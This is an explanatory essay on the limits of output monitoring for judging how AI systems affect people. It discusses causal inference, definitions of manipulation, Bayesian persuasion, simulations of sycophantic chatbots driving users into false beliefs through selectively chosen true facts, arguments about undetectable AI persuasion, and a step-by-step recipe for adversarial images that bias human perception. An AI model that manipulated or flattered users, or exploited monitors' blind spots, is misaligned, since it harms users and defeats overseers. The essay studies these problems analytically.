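# Why seeing everything an AI outputs may not show how it affects people

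## What an output monitor sees and what an effect on a person is

Output monitoring means overseeing an AI system by inspecting what it says, shows or does. Companies that run chatbots use both people and other AI models as inspectors. The practice is better suited to finding faults in the output itself, such as a false statement or instructions for making a poison, than to finding out how the output affects the person who reads it. An overseer, the person or system that judges whether the AI's conduct is acceptable, can have a complete record of a conversation and still not know whether it changed the reader's mind, by how much, or how.

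A small invented case shows the difficulty. Late one evening a user of a health shop's website tells its chatbot about a month of bad sleep and a big week coming up at work, and asks which of two supplements to buy. The chatbot answers that supplement A usually works on the first night but leaves some people groggy in the morning, that supplement B is gentler and takes about two weeks, and that with such a week ahead the user may not want to wait. The user types "ok, going with A, thanks". The log holds those three messages, the time, an account number and a score of 0.02 out of 1 from an automatic check for manipulation. (The setting is close to a real one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, offered participants a choice between two fictitious supplements, one stronger and riskier than the other, as part of nine studies with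 10,101 people.)

The log doesn't show whether the user went on to order A. A may already have been in the basket, a sister may have recommended it that morning, or "thanks" may just have been a polite way to end the conversation. The log also doesn't show whether the user was influenced by the claim about the first night, the remark about work, the plain reminder that A exists, or none of these. An overseer could find out some of this by matching the log against the shop's orders or by phoning the user. But no log contains what the user would have bought without the conversation, because that didn't happen.

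### How overseers inspect outputs

The crudest tool is a rule-based filter, which blocks a message or holds it for a person to check if it matches a fixed list of words or patterns. Human reviewers are slower but catch more of the context. Most large services combine automatic checks with human review. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for businesses that build on the company's models, recommends running every user prompt through a moderation service before the model receives it, and setting up an internal team to review flagged prompts.

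The reader of an AI's outputs is increasingly a language model, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "classifiers", versions of the company's Claude model that engineers have instructed or further trained to detect one type of policy violation each. Several can run at once during a conversation. Researchers also use language models to grade transcripts afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did this to count manipulative cues, which are features of a text such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline.

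Monitors of this sort can miss harm that only shows up across many conversations. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the page or one of thousands of clicks in a fraud against advertisers. To show human reviewers the overall pattern, the company has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. This makes fraud easier to spot but changes little for the sleepless user, because the summaries still cover only what the chatbot and its users typed.

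### An effect is a comparison

In statistics, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between what happens to them with it and what would have happened without it. Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce the idea in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies five days later, but would have lived without it. Hera receives one and is alive five days later, as she would have been without it. The transplant affected Zeus's survival but not Hera's. Hospital records would show only what happened after each transplant, and the reader knows the effects only because the example also states, "by divine revelation", what would have happened without the transplants.

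Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the same thought as a subtraction. Call the person *u*, the treatment *t* and the alternative *c*. Then

effect of *t* on *u* = *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

where *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the outcome if *u* gets the treatment and *Y*꜀(*u*) the outcome if *u* gets the alternative. With a purchase counted as 1 and no purchase as 0, the chatbot's effect on a single user is 1 (it made the sale), 0 (it made no difference) or −1 (it put the user off). Only one of the two terms ever becomes a fact. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and better logging does nothing to solve it.

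Holland saw two ways around this problem, both of which need assumptions. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch up and down feels entitled to conclude what the switch does, because earlier flicks don't change how the light responds. But a user who has read a chatbot's advice remembers it, so comparing a day with the conversation to a later day without it won't isolate the conversation's effect. Many experiments instead ask for an opinion before and after the conversation and record the "belief shift", the change in a person's rating of a statement. That rating can also change because the person had a second thought, got bored, or read the question more carefully the second time.

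The other way is to compare groups to estimate the average effect, rather than the effect on each person. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the output or to be in a control group that doesn't, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the estimate.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 users who get a chatbot's advice buy a product, compared with 550 of 1,000 in a control group. The estimated effect of the advice is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the usual margin of error) of about 0.7 to 9.3 points. Someone who read the 600 conversations that ended in a purchase would see 600 apparent successes, although the estimate implies that about 550 sales would have happened without the advice.

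It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot persuaded 50 people. Even the experiment doesn't establish that. These two invented audiences would both produce 600 sales with the advice and 550 without it:

| Users per 1,000 | Audience in which the advice puts nobody off | Audience in which it puts some people off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | 550 | 450 |
| Buy only with the advice | 50 | 150 |
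| Buy only without the advice | 0 | 100 |
| Never buy | 400 | 300 |

The advice could have won over anywhere from 50 to 450 people, and put off 50 fewer than it won over, because an average shows only the net effect. The statistician van Buuren notes in *Need for individual causal effects* that one can compute the average from the individual effects but never the reverse. Van Buuren also shows how misleading a comparison can be when the groups differ from the start. In an example about surgery, patients lived an average of 11 years with the operation and 5.4 without it, an apparent gain of 5.6 years, but operating on everyone would have shortened lives by two years on average.

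The effect can change even when the chatbot's text stays the same. Suppose the shop shows the same advice only to people who have already put the product in their basket, and 900 of 1,000 buy. In a control group of similar shoppers, 900 of 1,000 also buy, so the advice has no average effect on sales. Yet to anyone reading the transcripts, the advice would seem to have become more persuasive, because nine in ten conversations now end in a sale, up from six in ten. For this reason, Hernán and Robins insist that defining an average effect requires an outcome, the two actions being compared, and a stated population. A transcript contains only one of the two actions and sometimes the outcome.

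An effect is always relative to something else that might have happened, as Holland stressed, so it also matters what "no chatbot" means. The control group in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that leaned towards one option. The results therefore measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, which may well be less than its effect compared with reading nothing. An experiment can also understate the effect of advice if users who got it pass it on to friends in the control group, because sales then rise there as well. Hernán and Robins call this interference.

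### Whether, how much and by what mechanism

An overseer who asks what a chatbot did to its users may be asking whether it had an effect, how large the effect was, or what mechanism produced it. A randomised comparison answers the first two questions for a given population, but it doesn't identify the mechanism unless someone designs it to. Holland deliberately set mechanisms aside to concentrate on measuring effects. In the invented shop, the 5 points might come from accurate information about the product, from the remark about a big week at work, or simply from the chatbot mentioning the product's name. The sales figures would be the same in all three cases, but an overseer would probably want to leave the accurate information alone and might want to stop the remark.

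Answers to "how large?" often use three statistical terms. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers often state an effect as a fraction of it so they can compare results from different scales. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, where 0 means no such tendency. It does not by itself show that either causes the other. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so 1.0 means no difference. In the shop, the odds of buying are 600 to 400 with the advice and 550 to 450 without, so the ratio is about 1.23.

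### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

An effect need not be bad. If the chatbot told the user something true and useful about supplement A, and the user bought it for that reason, most people would call the conversation a success. Overseers worry about manipulation, but writers disagree about how it relates to persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, notes that some writers use "persuasion" only for influence by good reasons, while others also use it for manipulation. The broader use is more practical for experiments, because a model instructed to change someone's mind will tend to mix its methods. Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, including by good reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead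 of informing it.

The boundary is not sharp. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts, where every sentence may be true but the choice of sentences may still mislead. The remark about a big week at work is similarly ambiguous. It could be a relevant consideration, since the user raised it and a fast-acting product has an obvious appeal. It could equally be a push toward the product, and a slightly unfair one, because a big week is also a bad time to be groggy in the mornings.

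Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways in which manipulation can do harm. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, and on their account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is against the person's interests. Process harm can occur without outcome harm, as when a chatbot frightens a user into buying a supplement that happens to work. Philosophers mostly accept that this is still a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A person can also end up worse off without being manipulated, because honest advice can turn out badly.

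Output monitors cannot fully measure even process harm. Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for it, which is reasonable for a developer who has to judge a model before releasing it and can observe only the model's behaviour. But an appeal to guilt is only an attempt at manipulation. Whether it bypassed anyone's reasoning depends on the reader, who may have dismissed it.

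### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Philosophers' main disagreement over how to define manipulation affects what a monitor could find. "Manipulation is hidden influence", wrote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They meant influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, and that exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. This view is attractive because it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who face an argument or a threat usually know that someone is trying to influence them, whereas people who have been manipulated find out later, if ever, and feel tricked.

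Much of what people ordinarily call manipulation happens in plain sight. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though nobody has hidden anything from her. In another of Klenk's cases, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday knows why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products and does her best to ignore them, but starts to wonder about having children anyway. Noggle adds nagging and peer pressure, which can also be done openly, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

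Susser and colleagues anticipated the example of the guilt trip. They suspect that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide the tactic and failing. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so the manipulation has not strictly succeeded. Klenk's answer seems stronger. If a tactic stops being manipulation when the target notices it, then whether a car salesman manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was, and victims who could have spotted the trick start to seem at fault for missing it. The baby adverts are also evidence against the idea that knowing about an influence stops it from working.

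Klenk proposes that a manipulator is someone who wants a certain response and doesn't care whether their method shows the target any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because readers kept picturing someone lazy when the typical manipulator plans very carefully. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) focuses on the target instead and argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement.

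Under each definition, an overseer has to look beyond the transcript. Susser and colleagues' definition depends on what the user noticed, and Noggle's depends on whether the user made a mistake. Klenk's depends on whether the influencer cared, and it is far from obvious what "not caring" would mean for a chatbot. Jones and Bergen suggest that researchers can sometimes use facts about a model's behaviour or training instead of referring to its intentions. If the shop had trained its chatbot purely to raise sales, that would be a strong reason to call the remark about the big week manipulative on Klenk's view, even if the user saw through it and bought nothing. The same remark might be innocent if developers had trained the chatbot to help people choose well, even though the two logs would be identical.

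## Theoretical arguments that a visible output can have an unforeseen effect

An overseer with no control group might still predict how a chatbot's advice will affect people by reading it closely and thinking about how people behave, but only if the overseer knows how the advice produces its effects. Engineers judge a bridge from its drawings in much the same way.

### The air conditioner

*Cognitive uncontainability*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015), gives the best-known example of how that knowledge can be insufficient. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they could study every part and still have no reason to think that it cools anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. *Strong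 uncontainability*, a longer definition of the same idea, adds that they still wouldn't know what it does even if they had come up with the exact blueprint by luck.

Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" when it can use facts we don't know to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. This is a stronger condition than being hard to predict. A novice can't guess a strong chess program's next move, but knows the rules that the move exploits, and knows that the program won't tip over the board.

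The example proves that someone can see a whole design for cooling a house and still not foresee its effect, because the effect also depends on laws that aren't in the drawing. Extending this to a chatbot and its readers requires three more premises: the mind has regularities that words, images or sounds can exploit to produce a sizeable effect; overseers don't know about these regularities; and an AI can find and use them.

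Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the first two premises in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that people understand their own brains poorly and that brains do strange things, as in optical illusions, afterimages, hypnosis, mania and psychosis. This is decent evidence that the mind has responses nobody would guess from first principles, but weaker evidence that the undiscovered ones are powerful. Psychologists have known about afterimages for a long time, for example, and nobody has found a way to use them to sell products. A more recent possible example of an unexpected response comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which found that image changes computed to mislead neural networks also bias people's choices.

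*Strong uncontainability* lists general arguments for and against unforeseen effects. People in the 10th century had the same kind of brain as we do but could not have anticipated the 20th, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. On the other hand, some domains are understood well enough to rule out surprises. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, and nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. Human psychology is much less settled than chemistry, but salespeople, preachers and con artists have spent thousands of years looking for ways to influence people, which is some reason to doubt that many easy and powerful ones remain undiscovered.

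Yudkowsky's 11th-century observers see the sketch but not the machine running. If someone had switched it on, they would have felt the cold air within minutes, even if they never worked out where it came from. So the argument counts against predicting an effect by inspecting the output, but not against measuring the effect afterwards. *AGI Ruin* concludes more broadly that people cannot tell from the output of an AGI (an AI with general abilities at or above the human level) whether the consequences will be good, because they depend on a world that nobody fully understands. That seems too strong for a tic-tac-toe move, but right for advice whose effects depend on poorly understood psychology.

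### The prosecutor and the judge

An output can also steer people without using any unknown law of the mind. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that one person can steer another who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what is going on. ("Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.)

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge convicts if the evidence raises that probability to 0.5 or more. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose.

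With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. On average, 100 defendants would then divide as follows:

| | Result: "guilty" | Result: "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants (30) | 30 | 0 |
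| Innocent defendants (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's verdict | convicts all 60 | acquits all 40 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" result is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough for a conviction. (The model assumes that the judge settles a tie in the prosecutor's favour.) She convicts 60 people out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor can't push any further. If the investigation flagged 31 innocent people instead of 30, a "guilty" result would mean a 30 in 61 chance of guilt, and the judge would acquit everybody.

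This works because Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to where they began, which they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor chooses how to spread them around that average. Convincing the judge that 40 defendants are certainly innocent loses the prosecutor no convictions, since she was going to acquit them anyway, and it allows her belief in the guilt of the other 60 to rise to the threshold.

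The judge is no worse off by her own standard. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals, and she would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone. The harm falls on the 30 innocent defendants she convicts.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result shows that someone who controls which evidence is gathered can change a listener's decision without lying, even when the listener reasons correctly. It doesn't show a hidden mechanism, because the judge could easily do the sum above, and so could any overseer who knew the rule behind the reports. On Noggle's account of manipulation, the prosecutor hasn't manipulated the judge, because she makes no mistake.

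Someone monitoring an AI's outputs usually has less information than the judge, because they see the messages but don't know the rule that selected them. Suppose a laboratory ignored the evidence and returned "guilty" at random 60% of the time. Over many cases, its reports would look just like the prosecutor's, with the same wording and the same 60:40 split. But a "guilty" result from this laboratory would leave the probability of guilt at 0.3, so the judge ought to acquit. To tell the two apart, the monitor would need to know the rule, or know who was guilty in enough cases to infer it.

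Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure rule credible if the sender couldn't profit by tampering with the messages while keeping their overall distribution the same. A prosecutor who values every conviction equally passes this test, because swapping reports between defendants would gain nothing. In a used-car market, by contrast, they find that the seller can't credibly disclose anything useful, although a seller who could commit to a rule would choose to reveal everything. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) notes that it is difficult to monitor whether a sender keeps to an announced rule, and that a receiver who suspects the sender of breaking it may stop listening.

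Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result. A company that runs a chatbot makes no such promise, but later theory suggests that the assumption matters less than it appears to. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender may withhold results, and the receiver knows it. The sender can still do as well as before if the sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response to silence that the sender likes no better than the outcomes of the original scheme. In the courtroom, that response would be to acquit whenever the prosecutor presents no result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies cases where the sender does worse, roughly those in which the best scheme would sometimes leave the receiver with a belief that the sender would then want to change by revealing more.

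### The chatbot that agrees

A chatbot can mislead a rational person even if, unlike the prosecutor, it isn't aiming for a particular conclusion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) showed this by simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean a user growing more and more confident of an outlandish belief over a long series of exchanges with a chatbot. Many people blame this on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it.

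The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, where the true answer is that they are safe. The user starts out thinking both answers equally likely. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so someone who is 70% sure vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence that the user does not. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and otherwise to the false one. The chatbot reports one of the two pieces, and the user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

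An impartial chatbot picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

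In the first version, the user takes the chatbot to be impartial. Each headline multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so the user becomes 99% confident in the false answer after seeing 12 more headlines for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of such a run is below 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of the conversations end in a catastrophic spiral, because its claims carry no information and the user drifts toward whichever opinion they happened to voice first. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. For real models, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Fanous and colleagues of 50% to 70% sycophancy. They also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, whatever the user had said. It caused fewer spirals at every level, which suggests that agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false claims.

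To test whether preventing a chatbot from inventing things would help, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true headlines but could choose which ones. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

The model's numbers show how true statements can do this. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two headlines supports it with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and an always-sycophantic chatbot will report one that does. When the user voices the true belief, the chatbot reports a headline for the false answer only if it has no other, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. A user who is exactly undecided voices each belief half the time, and so hears a headline for the false answer 40% of the time, the same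 as from an impartial chatbot. That share rises as the user becomes surer of the false answer. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of it, most of the true headlines the sycophantic chatbot reports favour the false answer, and on average they push the user further in the wrong direction.

A monitor that fact-checked every reply would pass all of them. In a batch of first replies to undecided users, even the mix of headlines would look balanced. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to compare each reply with the opinion the user had just voiced, which is in the log. Ideally, it would also compare the reply with the headline the chatbot left out, but the log doesn't include that headline.

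Warning the user also helps, but only partly. In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not, at first, how sycophantic, and works out the degree of sycophancy and the answer to the question together. These users spiralled far less often. Their rate was still significantly above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, and it fell beyond 60%, where the flattery became easy to detect. With both remedies, the rate stayed above the baseline when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Oddly, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous to these forewarned users than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selected facts provide weaker statistical evidence of sycophancy than inventions do.

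Chandra and colleagues compare the forewarned user to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who also knows the strategy and is still persuaded. Unlike the prosecutor who persuades the judge, the chatbot aims only to please the user in the current round, and the user's false belief builds up as a by-product. An overseer who searched the chatbot's messages or training for an aim of promoting that belief would find none.

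The simulation shows that the loop can trap a rational reasoner under these assumptions, but it involved no people, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens to real users. Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot can't spiral. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical follow-up, models the user's opinion as having two stable states, one true and one delusional, and finds that outside evidence can move it back to the true one if the evidence is strong and authentic enough. A friend who knows something about vaccines might provide such evidence.

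### Weak levers, noise and the need for feedback

The main objections concern the air conditioner argument, because only that argument depends on undiscovered ways to influence the mind. One objection is that few strong ways to do this exist, discovered or not. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have managed. The group had not done this check, but thought it plausible that even a superintelligence would face a fairly low limit on its influence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

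Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform skilled humans at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that events have falsified these predictions or soon will. Newer evidence on persuasion makes that limit hard to defend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving. This doesn't quite settle the prediction about persuasion, since giving to charity isn't obviously against anyone's self-interest. Nor does it show that the systems found a method whose effect people couldn't foresee. They could have won by having more facts available, and covert persuasion has had only a small effect where researchers have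 tried it.

An AI may not need a powerful means of persuasion to influence people dangerously. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that gets several talented people attached to it and encourages them. Everybody knows that people do favours for those they like. An overseer could still miss this influence through inattention or lack of data, but that is a different problem from the one Yudkowsky describes.

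AI Impacts' main argument is that chaos in the brain may limit how well an AI can manipulate someone. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails, which happens after a few bounces for a pinball and after about ten days for the weather. Parts of the brain are also chaotic, and errors in predicting them typically grow severalfold in less than a second. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. This would fail if chaos makes an accurate simulation impossible. AI Impacts also thinks that inputs optimised to mislead a particular person are less likely if that person's exact response is unpredictable.

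This is a good argument against some of the more elaborate stories, such as one where an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. It is much weaker against ordinary influence, which doesn't require exact predictions about anyone. The supplement shop's chatbot raised sales from 550 to 600 per 1,000 users, and could do so without anyone knowing which users it would persuade. AI Impacts concedes that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that much human behaviour is clearly predictable some of the time.

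*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that the same reasoning would show that humans can't make plans. For the argument to limit AI in particular, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and nobody has. It can also be possible to control a system without predicting it. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. Similarly, a chatbot sees the user's reply after every message and can adjust what it says next. Noise is at least as much of a problem for the overseer, who has to guess the effect from the text alone and can't send another message to correct for a wrong guess.

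A stronger objection is that an AI would need feedback to learn undiscovered ways to influence people. Inventing an air conditioner requires building machines and seeing which ones blow cold, not just reading about houses. Similarly, a model trained on text has mostly read about people without observing how they respond to it. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* raises the possibility that an AI could practise on simulated people and do more of what works, and acknowledges having no good argument against this. A rough simulation that was right on average might be enough, but a simulation built from what people have written is also unlikely to include a form of influence that nobody has discovered.

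Real feedback is easier to get. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, describes existing commercial techniques as "brute-force attacks on the human mind", which companies found by trial and error on whole populations, without a deep understanding of how people think. Sycophancy seems to have a similar origin. Chandra and colleagues explain that users tend to rate agreeable answers higher, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree, whether or not anyone wanted it to. It is therefore fairly plausible that an AI could find ways to influence people, at least when the effects show up in ratings, clicks or sales. The company running the service has the same feedback, and could check it for what its model has learned to do to people.

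## Laboratory experiments on illusions and on inputs optimised to mislead people

People can inspect every part of a still picture, so pictures are a convenient way to test whether people can foresee an effect by examining its cause. Optical illusions suggest that people often can't tell how a picture will affect them by examining it.

### Two illusions

In 1889 the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a drawing of equally long lines with different endings. A line with an arrowhead at each end looks shorter than one whose fins spread outwards, like a Y at each end. Someone who has just measured both lines and knows that they are equal still sees one as longer.

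The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the brain reads the fins as perspective. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. When two lines take up the same space in the eye, the brain treats the one that seems further away as larger. But the illusion also works when circles or squares replace the fins, and those don't look like corners. A rival explanation is that the visual system fails to separate the line from its endings and partly measures the whole figure, which is longer when the fins spread outwards. Psychologists still disagree about the cause.

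In February 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because people couldn't agree on its colours. Some saw blue and black and others white and gold, even on the same screen. The real dress was blue and black. The usual explanation is colour constancy, in which the brain discounts the colour of the light so that a white shirt looks white both at noon and under a lamp. The photograph gives few clues about the lighting. People whose brains assume a bluish shadow discount the blue and see white and gold, while people whose brains assume yellowish lamplight see blue and black. The reason people make different assumptions is less clear.

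People discovered both effects by looking at the images, and explained them only afterwards. An inspector who judges a picture by looking at it is running a small experiment with themselves as the only participant. This works for the Müller-Lyer lines, because most people respond to them in the same way, but it fails for the dress, because an inspector who saw white and gold would have had no reason to suspect that anyone saw different colours.

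### How to make an adversarial image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly and by optimisation, so that the system receiving it makes a chosen error. The classic targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and give a probability for each of a list of labels. To a computer, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. To make a classifier label a photograph of a vase as a cat, an attacker can proceed as follows:

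1. Give the network the photograph and calculate how the probability of "cat" would change if each number went up slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient.
2. Move every number one small step up or down, whichever raises the probability.
3. Bring back any number that has strayed from its original value by more than a fixed cap, written ε.
4. Repeat with the new image.

In symbols, if *X* is the original photograph and *X*ₙ the image after *n* steps,

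*X*ₙ = clip(*X*ₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇*J*), *X* − ε, *X* + ε), where *J* = −log *P*(cat | *X*ₙ₋₁)

Here α is the size of a step, "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, and "clip" applies the cap. *J* falls as the probability of "cat" rises, so each step moves against its gradient. With ε = 2, no number changes by more than 2 on the 255-point scale, but almost 200,000 changes together push the network towards "cat". The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

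Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, but an image altered to fool one neural network often fools others. It is more likely to do so if the attacker averages the scores of several networks and follows the gradient of that average. The attacker hopes the change will then exploit something that many visual systems respond to, perhaps including ours.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on images altered to fool image-recognition networks. The researchers designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave some of the networks an extra layer that imitates how the eye loses detail away from the centre of gaze. For the main test they kept only images that fooled all ten. They let each pixel value change by at most 32 levels, which was enough for people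 to notice but not enough to alter what an unhurried viewer would call the picture.

Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise patterns. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation (the pattern of changes) upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the change, but the change no longer matched the picture. The upright version fooled two networks that had not been used to create it 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down version fooled them at most 1.5% of the time.

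People made more mistakes with the upright version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and put the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Some participants did more than one of the three tasks, and accuracy was lower with the upright version in only 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task.

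People may have made more mistakes just because the perturbation covered up something useful, such as a dog's muzzle. So Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". Covering up details of the aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer either answer, but they chose the target label more often than chance for all three pairs of labels.

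An anonymous reviewer, whose report the NIPS conference (2018) published alongside the paper, objected that people don't normally see the world under a time limit, and wondered whether cats and dogs just look alike at a glance. The upside-down control mostly rules out that explanation, since cats and dogs look equally alike in both versions. The objection about the time limit was fair, because the experiment used a high-speed display to make people unreliable enough for a small influence to show.

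### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, removed the time limit. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side until the participant chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions came from the same photograph, so its original content couldn't determine the choice. The researchers capped the change to each pixel at 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They also rotated, resized and shifted the image at random while computing the changes, so that the effect would persist across different screens and viewing angles.

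They ran three main versions, because each has a weakness that another covers:

| The two pictures | People | Choices above 50% in the predicted direction (95% interval) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | The change might only sharpen or blur the cat |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One picture might look more distorted |
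| An object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question is strange when neither picture shows a cat |

The experiments used several target classes, and "cat" stands for all of them here. The last version is the most convincing because participants gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, which neither blur nor distortion can explain.

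Even the smallest change had a tiny but reliable effect. With a cap of 2 levels in the cat-and-truck version, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a neural network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, describes the bias at this level as 2 to 3% in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He also asked the audience to vote on one pair, and about 50% more hands went up for the "cat", which would be a split of 60 to 40. A show of hands on a single example is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

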